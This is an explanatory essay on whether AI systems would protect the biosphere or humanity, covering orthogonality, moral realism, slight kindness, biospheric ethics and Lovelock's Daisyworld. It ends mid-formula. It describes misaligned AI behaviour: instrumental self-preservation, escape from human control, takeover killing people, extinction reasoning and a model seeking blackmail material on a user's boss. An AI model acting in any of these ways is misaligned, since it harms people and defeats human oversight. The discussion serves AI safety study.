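# Whether machines would have reasons to protect the Earth or humanity, and whether civilisations always destroy themselves

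## The two questions and the ideas they rest on

In discussions of humanity's future, artificial intelligence (AI) appears both as a possible cause of humanity's end and as a possible protector against it. Two questions underlie these roles. The first is whether an AI system would have any reason to protect the living planet or to stop people from destroying themselves, either as an end in itself or as a means to something else. The second is whether technological civilisations tend to destroy themselves, or are even bound to, through nuclear war, pandemics or some other means.

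People ask the two questions together because the answer to one affects how much the other matters. If civilisations usually destroy themselves for reasons unrelated to machines, a machine able to prevent this might be worth some risk. But if machines would have no reason to prevent it, powerful ones would only add another danger.

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement, reproduced in ControlAI's *Extinction from AI*, that the risk of extinction from AI deserves global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the biggest AI companies signed it. Lila Ibrahim, the chief AI readiness officer of Google DeepMind, also signed, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that experts mostly have two routes to catastrophe in mind: people use very powerful AI as a weapon, or people lose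 control of it. By September 2026 the worry had reached heads of government. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* describes a declaration in which Singapore, the European Union and 19 other countries asked for international oversight of the most advanced models. Thirteen days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade.

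The hope that AI will protect humanity is about as old as the fear that it will do harm. Both appear in the title of a 2008 chapter by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) writes that a superintelligence could advise on the likely results of world-scale decisions, help states coordinate to avoid war, and counter new biological weapons, provided it is "aligned". A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task, and "aligned" roughly means that it pursues the goals its developers intended. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, shares both the hope and the fear. In an interview with Perrigo (2025), *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI's Endgame*, he said he would be "very worried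 about society today" if not for the prospect of transformative AI, and also described at length how AI could go wrong. Other public figures disagree over whether AI would be humanity's protector or its successor.

The question about civilisations in general often comes up in discussions of extraterrestrial life. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, begins with a scene from the film *Contact* in which an astronomer says she would ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves. That same month, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, an audience member told Amodei and Hassabis that the strongest argument for doom was the absence of visible intelligent life elsewhere in the Galaxy, but Hassabis rejected the inference.

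### Three things a machine might protect

"Protecting the Earth or humanity" covers at least three things: the biosphere (all living things, with the soil, water and air they depend on), human survival, and human welfare (how well people's lives go). People usually talk about these together, because most who want to save the planet also want people to go on living on it, and living well. A machine would not necessarily group them in the same way.

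Amodei describes how an AI's sincere concern for the biosphere could make it dangerous to people. A model that had read a great deal about morality might take moral ideas to extremes and decide that exterminating humanity is justified because humans eat animals or have driven some species to extinction.

A machine that cared only about the survival of the human species would be satisfied with a few thousand people in sealed shelters, fed from tanks and never allowed out, no matter how miserable they were or what had happened to the Earth's surface.

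A machine that cared about people's welfare might also risk the survival of the species. In a calculation by Bostrom, people now alive have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, they have about 1,400 years if all goes well, because medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and none if it goes badly, because everyone dies at once. If x is the chance of the bad result, building superintelligence raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means x is below about 97 per cent. A machine that applied only this rule could, out of concern for the people now alive, accept a gamble that would very probably end the species. Bostrom deliberately counts only the interests of existing people here and leaves future generations for separate treatment, and the paper's fuller models also allow for waiting until the risk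 falls.

### Final goals and instrumental reasons

Imagine a machine that manages a data centre, a building full of computer chips that run hot and need water to carry the heat away. The machine has one final goal, something it wants for its own sake: to keep the chips running. Silt and algae clog the cooling pipes, so it also wants the nearby river clean. That gives it an instrumental reason to protect the river, a reason to do or protect something because it helps to reach another goal. ("Wants" here describes only how the machine chooses. It picks the actions that it predicts will bring about a certain result, and whether it feels anything is a separate matter.)

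For a while the machine may look like a conservationist. It monitors the water, and if a factory upstream dumps waste, it complains to the authorities. Then engineers install a sealed cooling system that takes nothing from the river. The machine no longer has a reason to object to the factory, although neither the river nor the machine's final goal has changed.

Even before the new cooling system arrives, the machine has reason to keep the river clean only so that the water is good for its pipes. A dose of poison that kills the algae is therefore an improvement, whatever it does to the fish, and the machine has no reason to protect a river a hundred kilometres away with no pipe in it. A machine whose final goal was the health of rivers would behave differently in each case, and it would have as much reason to guard the river after the new system arrived as before.

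Bostrom set out this way of reasoning about machines in an earlier paper, *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where the standard example is a machine's own survival. An agent whose goal reaches into the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists. Bostrom therefore argues that even an agent that places no final value on its own survival would often have an instrumental reason to preserve itself. People have many reasons of this kind. In Bostrom's example, they fill out tax returns to avoid the trouble that follows if they don't, though nobody has a drive to do it.

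The two kinds of reason also respond differently to new information. A capable agent drops or replaces an intermediate aim whenever it learns of a better route to its final goal. But it has an instrumental reason to keep the final goal itself, because it would stop working towards that goal if the goal changed. Bostrom allows exceptions, such as an agent that alters its own goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain.

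Legal Planet's *Do Androids Dream of Endangered Sheep?*, a speculative post on an environmental-law blog, lists reasons why very intelligent machines might care about nature. Some are instrumental. Machines that relied on human workers might want to prevent pollution that made those workers ill, and they might want a stable climate because disruption would damage their facilities. The post also considers machines designed to care about the environment, and machines in which empathy for animals or an appreciation of natural beauty arises spontaneously. Concern of that sort could amount to a final goal.

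A real system's motives may be less simple than the data-centre manager's. Amodei objects to the assumption that AI models must single-mindedly pursue a narrow goal, and reports that models pick up a vast range of humanlike motivations from the human writing in their training data. Such a system could have several final goals at once, and both kinds of reason to protect the same river, as an angler may love the river and also want the fish.

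### What "destroy" can mean

The claim that a civilisation will destroy itself can refer to any of four outcomes. One is extinction, the death of every human being, which is a very demanding standard. A war or plague that killed nine people in ten would be far worse than anything in recorded history, but it would leave some 800 million people alive, roughly the world's population in the mid-eighteenth century.

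A collapse is the loss of a society's institutions, technology or population, short of extinction. It may be temporary, since the survivors' descendants might rebuild cities, science and industry after a few generations or a few thousand years. In a permanent collapse, people go on living, perhaps for as long as the species would have lasted anyway, but never regain an advanced civilisation. This could happen, for example, if their ancestors had used up the ores and fuels that were easy to reach.

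The remaining outcome, which matters mainly to astronomers, is that a civilisation loses the ability to signal across space and stops giving off radio waves or anything else a distant telescope could pick up. Extinction or collapse would normally cause this, but a civilisation could also fall silent without harm if it moved its communications from powerful transmitters to cables. The two cases would look the same from another star. Conversely, a civilisation's machines might stay active and visible after its people had died.

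### Possible, likely, inevitable

Claims about self-destruction also come in three strengths. Showing that it is possible requires only one route by which a civilisation could destroy itself, with no step that physics or biology rules out. Showing that it is likely is much harder, because it also requires an estimate of how often civilisations would take such a route over a stated period. Writers do not always make clear whether they mean "likely this century" or "likely before the Sun burns out", which are very different claims.

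Inevitability is a stronger claim still. It means that every technological civilisation destroys itself sooner or later, whatever it does. A civilisation that permanently avoided self-destruction would refute the claim, but one that has only survived so far does not, unless the claim set a deadline. A society that survived for billions of years and then perished with its star would not have destroyed itself.

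Amodei's essay distinguishes the three strengths when discussing misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Amodei denies that misalignment is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles", but considers it a real risk with a measurable probability. The essay does describe humanity's passage through a period of enormous new power as inevitable, but it leaves the outcome open.

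The strength of a claim and the outcome it describes can vary independently. A person can consistently believe that collapse is likely, that permanent collapse is possible but improbable, and that extinction by nuclear war is close to impossible.

### Hazard rates, the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox

Arguments about how long civilisations last often use a hazard rate, which is the chance that a civilisation that has survived to the start of a given year or century ends during it. With a hazard rate of 1 per cent a century, on average 99 out of every 100 civilisations that reach the start of a century survive to its end. The rate can change. New weapons might raise it, and better defences or politics might lower it.

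Bostrom compares the decision whether to build superintelligence to a heart patient's decision whether to have surgery. A patient with severe, untreated heart disease has a small chance of dying on any given day, but the risk adds up over time. Surgery carries a much larger risk on the day itself and, if it succeeds, leaves a lower daily risk afterwards. The untreated disease stands for all the ordinary ways in which people die and the other dangers they face before superintelligence is built.

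When a hazard rate is constant, the average survival time is one divided by the rate. Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years comes from this rule. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of about 0.07 per cent a year, and 1 divided by 0.0007 is a little over 1,400.

The lifetime of civilisations is also one of the terms in the Drake equation, a product of factors that estimates how many detectable civilisations exist in the Galaxy at one time. The astronomer Frank Drake wrote it in 1961 to give some order to a small meeting on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence:

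N = R∗ × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

N is the number of detectable civilisations. The other symbols have these meanings, with the guesses that Drake and his colleagues made in 1961 in brackets:

- R∗: the number of new stars that form in the Galaxy each year (1)
- fp: the fraction of those stars that have planets (0.2 to 0.5)
- ne: for each star with planets, the number of planets that could support life (1 to 5)
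- fl: the fraction of those planets on which life appears (1)
- fi: the fraction of planets with life on which intelligence evolves (1)
- fc: the fraction of intelligent civilisations whose technology gives off signs that others could detect (0.1 to 0.2)
- L: the number of years for which such a civilisation goes on giving off those signs (1,000 to 100 million)

Multiplying all the factors before L gives the number of new detectable civilisations per year. Multiplying that by L, the number of years each one lasts, gives N, the number present at any time, just as a school with 100 new pupils a year and a five-year course has 500 pupils. The lowest guesses from 1961 give an N of 20 and the highest give 50 million. Nearly all of that spread comes from L, which varies by a factor of 100,000, compared with only 25 for the other factors combined. Astronomers now have fair estimates of star formation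 (one to three new stars a year) and know that most stars have planets. The factors for life, intelligence, technology and lifetime are still guesses.

L measures how long a civilisation stays detectable, which can differ from how long it exists. A society that moves its communications to cables shortens its L without otherwise harming itself. One that collapses, recovers and starts transmitting again becomes detectable for a second period.

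The Fermi paradox is the tension between the many places where civilisations could arise and the absence of any sign of them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was. The Galaxy contains between 200 and 400 billion stars. Many are far older than the Sun, so civilisations elsewhere could have had a head start of millions or even billions of years. A civilisation using slow ships, nearly within reach of present technology, could spread across the Galaxy in roughly 5 to 50 million years, which is brief by geological standards. Yet nobody has found a signal, a probe or an abandoned machine. Perhaps civilisations hardly ever arise, or they exist and humans have failed to notice them. Or perhaps L is short, because societies that learn to signal across space soon destroy themselves.

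## Whether intelligence brings concern for living things

Many people who hope that AI will protect the living world expect intelligence to bring concern for it. They think a machine far wiser than any person should also be more considerate towards people, and perhaps towards whales and forests. If they were right, the machine would protect living things as a final goal, without anyone having to design that goal in.

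### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom argued in 2012 that we cannot count on intelligence to bring concern for living things. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, and here the two axes are intelligence and goals. A brilliant agent could in principle want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

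"Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. That skill does not determine which ends to pursue. An agent that knows enough chemistry, engineering and politics to restore a coral reef could use the same knowledge to quarry the reef for limestone.

Bostrom thinks people find it strange that an intelligent mind could lack human concerns because every intelligent mind they have met is human. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains were nearly identical, and their minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. Even an intelligent alien would probably care about food, injury and offspring, because it evolved. An artificial mind need not care about any of them. Bostrom borrows an example from Yudkowsky, who describes old science-fiction magazine covers on which bug-eyed monsters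 carried off women in torn dresses, as if a giant insect would find a woman attractive. Someone who assumes that any intelligent machine would find a panda worth saving may be making the same mistake.

The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a machine that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which agents could exist, not how hard each would be to build. Bostrom guessed that the goal of counting sand would be easier to build into a machine than humanlike values. He made that guess before today's language models, which, according to Amodei, pick up humanlike motivations from human writing.

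The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that a belief, even the belief that something is good, never moves anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could know everything about the value of rainforests and have no motivation to protect them. But Bostrom's thesis could still be true if Hume was wrong. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire might override them, or a machine might become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. It might even work so differently from a human mind that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

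Bostrom also distinguishes being intelligent from being fully reasonable. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a person who cares about future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and who would therefore choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom doesn't take a side, but points out that such a person could still be excellent at planning.

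All this shows only what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the use of the thesis as evidence that hostile AI is likely. The thesis equally allows a superintelligence devoted to the health of rivers. How likely either is depends on how people build and train the machines.

### Could a machine reason its way to morality?

The opposing view is that a superintelligence would necessarily have good goals. Dung (2024) rejects this view in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* but also explains its appeal. Cleverer people learn faster and reason better, presumably about right and wrong as well. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany, with exceptions such as the physicist Werner Heisenberg. This is weak evidence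 about machines, because all these people had a human upbringing and capacity for pity, and the Nazis targeted some of them, such as Albert Einstein.

A more ambitious argument doesn't depend on human psychology. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that humans and AI will come to agree about them. An AI that was a genuine moral agent would then follow these truths whether or not its designers wanted it to. The paper also considers the possibility that AI might adopt the values that evolved in humans as part of its own worldview.

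According to the mathematician Olle Häggström, in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the argument from moral truth requires three claims to be true. Moral realism is the claim that objective moral facts exist. Moral cognitivism, as Häggström uses the term, is the claim that any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what they are. Moral internalism is the claim that any such agent who knows them will act on them. Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

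A machine might plan a dam that would wipe out a species of fish, which people consider wrong. If moral realism is false, the machine has no moral fact to discover. It can note that people object, much as it might note their taste in music. If moral facts exist but cannot be discovered by reasoning, the machine may never learn that the dam is wrong. If it does learn this but the knowledge does not motivate it, it builds the dam anyway. Häggström gives the example of a superintelligence that wants only to win at the board game Go. It could work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments and still do it, because it does not care about the Commandments.

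Philosophers dispute all three claims, and the argument works only if internalism is unusually strong. Many internalists hold only that someone who judges an act wrong has some motive to avoid it, which a stronger desire can outweigh, so that motive would not be enough to stop the dam. Dung argues that people who infer good goals from realism and internalism misunderstand what internalism implies. Bostrom adds that even if anyone who fully understood the moral facts would have to obey them, a machine might be excellent at planning but lack a faculty that full understanding requires.

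The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligence that wanted to make as many paperclips as possible could not see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström replied that the machine would need a standard for comparing the two goals, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. By that standard, it should usually keep its present goal. If it switched because preserving ecosystems was worthier, its goal must have been something like "make paperclips until a worthier goal turns up" all along. Häggström admits that this reply is somewhat circular. It assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of this kind, which would be false if the Tall Order were true.

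Häggström describes one way to turn the paperclip machine into a conservationist. A more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the machine and tells it to adopt the same goal. If the machine refuses, the captor will smash the machine and destroy any paperclips it finds. If the machine agrees, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, as big as Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise. The machine works out that agreeing will lead to more paperclips, so it makes protecting ecosystems its final goal. It does this because of a threat and a bribe, without any moral insight.

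Other positions lie between the two extremes. Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with asking where a machine's goals could settle as it reflected on them. They could settle almost anywhere under the orthogonality thesis, but in only one place under the Tall Order. If they could settle in several places, some good for living things and some bad, the machine's initial goals would determine where they ended up. Its designers would then have less freedom than the orthogonality thesis implies, but their choices would still matter.

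### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The philosophers Müller and Cannon raise a different objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). They describe the usual argument for AI risk as having two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The conclusion is that superintelligence threatens humanity's existence. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true on a charitable reading, but only because "intelligence" means something different in each. A machine would need general intelligence, of the human kind but greater, to escape human control. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. People with general intelligence can also ask whether a goal is worth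 pursuing.

Müller and Cannon's main example is a vastly improved Go program. People who worry about AI suppose that it could work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary that these people also seem to suppose it could not work out that stabbing a person hurts, or that some things matter more than Go. A program that considers only the board is no danger to anyone. Once it also considers power supplies and its opponent's psychology, it has already learned to look beyond its task, and they see no reason why it should stop before it gets to ethics.

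Müller and Cannon list four ways to defend this position. Intelligent machines might be unable to reflect on their goals, or might be able to but not do it. They might reflect on their goals but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the result. Müller and Cannon reply that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals and thinks it sometimes would, but expects it to revise them only in unusual cases, such as the captor's offer. Being able to consider a thought doesn't mean concluding that it is true. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence would help it avoid believing so. The Go machine could also consider whether killing everyone is bad, other things being equal. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", and the number of wins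 stays the same, it would conclude that killing everyone is not bad. That conclusion is a mistake only if "bad" also has an objective meaning. Häggström suggests that people change their aims more readily partly because they are confused about what they want.

This brings the dispute back to the Tall Order. A machine that can reflect could change its goals, but that ability does not give it a reason to change them in favour of living things. Müller and Cannon still have a point against assuming that goals stay fixed, since the only general intelligences observed so far are human, and human goals shift. They also think a highly capable machine with only instrumental intelligence could cause very great damage if people designed or used it badly, so they do not conclude that AI is safe.

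### Humans as a protected species

Another hope relies on an analogy and needs no moral facts. Humans are much more powerful than other animals, yet some of them work hard to keep other species from dying out, so a powerful AI might do the same for humans. *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues against this, mainly on the grounds that an AI would probably end up with strange desires of its own and no humanlike wish to conserve nature.

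They also argue that such a wish would do people little good. Humans favour the species they find beautiful or interesting. They campaign for pandas, while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog died out in obscurity. Many would gladly be rid of the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Screwworm flies lay eggs in living animals, and the larvae cause extreme pain as they eat their way out. With good enough technology, people might redesign the fly to stop this. An AI with the same sort of concern for nature might find some human states of mind as abhorrent as people find the screwworm, and breed humans who could not feel loneliness or enjoy music.

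This reply works better against the hope that people would live well than against the hope that they would survive, because redesigned humans would still be alive. An AI might also happen to like having people around, in which case it would spare them. Soares notes in *But why would the AI kill us?* that horses survived losing their economic use because some people like them. But he thinks nobody yet knows how to make such an AI.

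### Slight kindness

Even a slight concern for people might be enough for an AI to treat them well. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, debated with Soares whether a misaligned AI might have slight kindness, a very weak preference that existing weaker beings get what they want. Christiano measured this by the share of its resources that an agent would use to help them. Soares preferred the word "pseudokindness", and called a share of one trillionth "pico-pseudokindness". A trillionth would still be a large amount for an AI that controlled the energy of whole stars. Soares accepted that people now alive would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI used that much to satisfy their preferences in precisely the right way.

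Christiano's first evidence was humanity, the only intelligent species anyone has observed. Humans kill cows when it serves some other purpose, but they also care a little about what cows want. Christiano thought that humanity as a whole would give much more than a millionth of its resources to protecting the preferences of weaker beings. He therefore thought it would be odd to feel sure that AI systems would have less than a millionth as much kindness as humans do.

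One example can be strong evidence against an extreme claim. Suppose someone is 99 per cent confident that kindness appears in only one intelligent species in a trillion, and leaves a 1 per cent chance that it appears in half of them. Observing that humans are kind should move this person almost entirely to the second theory, which makes that observation far more likely. But a single case cannot show whether the true share is nearer to a half or a tenth, and it may not apply to AI systems, because people do not produce them in the way that evolution produces species.

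The inference would also fail if people were asking about kindness only because humans happen to have it, since they would have chosen the trait to fit the evidence. Christiano thought this was a fair objection to predicting that AI will like art. But any species, kind or not, that built a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI was going to kill it.

Christiano then argued that the kindness in question is too small for selection to remove. Evolution tends to eliminate traits that reduce an organism's chances of reproducing, and AI training tends to eliminate behaviour that lowers a system's score. A preference that uses a trillionth of an agent's resources hardly affects reproduction or the score. Whether an agent has such a preference would therefore depend on accidents of how its mind formed, and a mind with many loosely related preferences has many chances to include a kind one.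 Developers also train AI systems to imitate humans and reward them for appearing kind.

Yudkowsky had listed about ten accidents of human development that might explain human kindness, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to predict what others will do, and inferred that other minds were unlikely to develop the same way. Christiano argued the opposite, that if many separate things can each add some kindness, other minds will probably have their own sources of it. He did find one counterargument compelling. Evolution shaped humans while they were not very clever, whereas developers keep training AI systems as they become more intelligent. If kindness were a serious disadvantage in training, enough training would eventually remove it.

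Soares' main reply was about what an AI would count as helping. It might grant every wish, and only the most careful people would use their wishes in ways that left them alive and well. An AI that tried to satisfy a baby's preferences might not let the baby grow up. Soares doubted that even humans have the kind of kindness that Christiano described. If they met a young alien civilisation, they would probably want to teach the aliens about friendship instead of giving them what they asked for. Setting aside a small share of resources for humans offers no protection, because an AI might always find something it liked slightly better than helping the actual humans and use the resources for that.

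Christiano replied that when people try to help someone and find that the person hates the proposed help, most of them try something else. A helper does not need a complete theory of human welfare to learn that people do not want to die. Soares answered that the harm could be gradual, and that people might agree to every step and still reach an outcome they would have refused at the start. He compared them to teenagers with the power to make their current philosophy permanent.

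Oliver Habryka, who also took part, doubted that kindness would survive a superintelligence's reflection. He thought an AI that reflected enough on kindness might see no reason to favour existing beings over better ones it could create. Christiano took this to be a claim about what humans would also conclude after enough reflection, and he did not believe humans would give up nearly all their concern for existing creatures. Another participant asked why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness should not also have a trillionth part of cruelty. Christiano accepted that an AI might have preferences that conflicted with people's, and said he was arguing only against the claim that it would be indifferent to people.

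By the end, Soares had moved a little towards the view that a misaligned AI would keep people alive but warp them, and thought there was at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that random drives commonly include preferences about existing beings. Christiano, the more optimistic of the two, still thought that an AI takeover had about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a later page of the If Anyone Builds It supplement, keeps to Soares' main point that there are many ways an AI's preferences could be slightly human, and most of them would not give humanity a slightly nice future.

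Slight kindness therefore makes it less certain that a misaligned AI would kill everyone, but it offers much less assurance about how the survivors would live. Such kindness is also directed at beings that have wishes, so it would give an AI reason to protect a forest only for the sake of the people and animals that wanted it there.

### Minds with many values

Christiano's argument relies partly on minds having many different preferences. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel goes further and argues that real-world intelligence requires them. He writes that evolution gave animals many partly independent mechanisms that steer them away from danger and towards what they need. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Hunger, fear, curiosity and attachment work in similar ways, and no part of the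 brain adds them up into one score. They often conflict, which Heylighen sees as useful because an extreme plan that satisfies one value meets resistance from the others.

Heylighen argues that an agent with a single goal would face an impossible calculation. A chess player has about 30 possible moves per turn over about 60 turns, which gives 30<sup>60</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences of moves. That is more than the number of particles in the universe, and the real world is far more complicated than chess. Animals cope because their values direct their attention to what matters, and language models do so by picking up human values along with human knowledge from their training texts. Heylighen therefore expects that a model asked to design the best possible paperclip factory would never propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training would make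 that a plausible next step.

The calculation rules out an agent that examines every possibility, but an agent can pursue one final goal without doing that. Chess programs beat the best human players although they examine only a tiny fraction of the possible games. Heylighen replies that such shortcuts usually work only for a particular kind of problem. But a machine might learn many shortcuts and use them all for the same goal. The argument also doesn't refute Bostrom's thesis as a claim about which minds are possible, since Heylighen's evidence comes from minds that evolution or human writing has shaped.

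Having many values does not guarantee concern for life either. Soares makes this point with a parable, reprinted in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities* from If Anyone Builds It. An engineer feels reassured because an AI's values are bound to be complex. The AI then burns the biosphere for fuel and fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows that satisfy drives it picked up in training. Every puppet speaks different lines, but the shows have no audience.

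Heylighen's case for current systems is stronger because it rests on the source of their values, which come from human writing, and most published writing condemns murder. But Heylighen also warns that an AI helping a user who is about to lose a job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss, and relies on further training to prevent this. Experiments are needed to show how often models do such things. Heylighen also denies that AI has any drives of its own, arguing that its goals come from its users and that it would do nothing to restore its power supply. On this account, a language model has no motive to wipe people out, and its concern for a river depends entirely on its training and its users' requests.

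### When concern for life counts against people

An AI that sincerely cared about living things might still not want humans to survive. Amodei gives the example of a model that turns against people because they eat animals. This is also a problem for people who want to deliberately give AI a concern for nature. *AI Needs Biospheric Ethics*, an anonymous paper submitted to the 2025 NeurIPS conference on machine learning, proposes that AI should care for the whole planetary system and not just for one species. Its first argument is that AI should not harm humans, and harming the biosphere harms humans, so AI should not harm the biosphere. Its second argument starts from the possibility that the biosphere has moral rights of its own.

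The argument from rights contains no rule against harming people, and the paper acknowledges the worry that an AI might kill humans because they destroy the biosphere. It answers that humans are an integral part of the biosphere, so a ban on harming the biosphere also protects them. This does not fit well with the paper's definition of harm, which treats death as a normal part of nature's cycles and counts as harm breaking those cycles, destroying natural systems faster than they can recover, or reducing the number of living beings they can support. By that definition, an AI could judge that removing humans, who cause most deforestation, would leave the biosphere better off. The argument from human interests avoids this result only because it begins with a separate rule against harming people.

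Concern for happiness can have the same result. Häggström recalls a passage in the 2014 book *Superintelligence* where Bostrom supposes that hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter, is the objective moral truth. An AI that acted on it would have reason to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever arrangement produced the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so the AI would convert people as well. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which humans and animals would keep the Milky Way and the AI would convert the other hundred billion galaxies. But if the Tall Order were true, people might have no say in what the AI did.

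In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017) imagines a superintelligence that respects human interests completely and that people recognise as a better moral reasoner than themselves. It finds that conscious creatures suffer much more than they realise, and that their lives almost never reach even a neutral balance of good and bad. It notices that people consider it more urgent to relieve suffering than to make a contented person happier, and infers that reducing suffering is their deeper value. It also knows that nobody can suffer from not existing. It concludes that it would be best for future conscious beings on Earth never to exist. In Metzinger's account, people cannot accept this because evolution has given them an "existence bias", a readiness to do almost anything to go on living.

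Metzinger presents this as a logical possibility, not a prediction. It need not involve violence, since anti-natalists, who think it is bad to be born, generally want people to stop having children, not to be killed. It also doesn't require objective moral facts, because the AI only tries to make people's own moral intuitions consistent. Metzinger concedes that the claim about suffering may be false, or that an AI might make it false by changing human brains so that people's lives went well. Even then, wild animals would go on suffering. Müller and Cannon do not advocate human extinction, but they also think there are some arguments that it would be the ethically best outcome, and that a superintelligence might accept them.

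Lukas Gloor argues in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment* that the outcome depends on what the machine's makers mean by "ethics". If the machine learned people's values from the choices they actually make, it could never conclude that their wish to live was a bias. If it worked out what they would want if they were better informed and more consistent, it might reach that conclusion, but people's wishes can be made consistent in many ways, and the makers would have to choose among them. They would have to decide beforehand whether the machine could ever treat the wish to go on existing as an error. Gloor also thinks that Metzinger's machine overlooks people's life goals and what gives their lives meaning.

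## What machines would need from the Earth and from people

A machine that cared nothing for living things would still have an instrumental reason to protect them if it could not run without them. The British scientist James Lovelock based a hopeful forecast on this idea in the 2019 book *Novacene*. Lovelock was famous for Gaia theory, which treats the Earth's rocks, oceans, air and living things as one system that keeps the planet fit for life. In an extract from the book, Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), he predicts that "cyborgs" will soon be thousands of times more intelligent than people. He uses the word for electronic beings that design and build themselves, starting from today's AI systems. His reasons for not fearing them come to this:

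1. The Sun grows brighter as it ages, so the Earth receives more and more heat.
2. Living things keep the Earth cool, largely by taking carbon dioxide out of the air.
3. Electronic beings, like people, could not survive on a planet that became too hot.
4. They will therefore preserve organic life, including humans, so that it goes on cooling the planet.

The conclusion follows only if we also assume that machines could find no better way to cool the planet and that people help cool it.

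### Daisyworld and the real Earth

In 1983 Lovelock and the atmospheric scientist Andrew Watson published a computer model called Daisyworld, which shows how living things could steady a planet's temperature without intending to. *Modeling structural change in spatial system dynamics* (2014) explains how it works. An imaginary planet has black daisies, white daisies and bare ground. Both kinds of daisy grow best at 22.5°C. Black daisies absorb sunlight and warm the patch around them, while white daisies reflect it and cool theirs. When the planet is too cold, this local warmth helps black daisies grow, and as they spread they warm the whole planet. When it is too hot, white daisies spread and cool it.

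The planet's temperature, measured from absolute zero, rises with the fourth root of the sunlight it absorbs. If the planet is at 22.5°C and reflects half its sunlight, a 10 per cent brighter star warms it by about 7°C if nothing else changes. But if white daisies have room to spread until the planet reflects 54.5 per cent, it absorbs no more sunlight than before and stays at 22.5°C.

Appleyard recalls in *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia* that the biologist Richard Dawkins thought Gaia theory conflicted with Darwinian evolution. The Daisyworld model answers that objection by showing that ordinary competition between two plants can be enough to regulate temperature. But Daisyworld is much weaker evidence about the Earth. *Exo-Daisy World* (2024), which extends the model, describes it as a toy that is not meant to represent the complexities of a real biosphere.

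The main process that regulates the Earth's temperature over the long term is partly chemical. Rain carries carbon dioxide out of the air and reacts with silicate rock, and the carbon ends up on the sea floor as carbonate. Warmth speeds up this weathering, which removes more carbon dioxide and cools the planet. Sea creatures make much of the carbonate into shells, but Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, note that carbonate would still settle out of seawater without them.

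Life does make the thermostat settle at a lower temperature. According to Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, experiments suggest that plants speed up weathering by a factor of about 2 to 10. If they all died, carbon dioxide from volcanoes would build up until the extra warmth and carbon dioxide made up for the loss. The weathering formula that Graham and colleagues use allows a rough calculation of the final warming, ΔT:

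ΔT/13.7 + 0.25 × ln 2 × ΔT/3 = ln f

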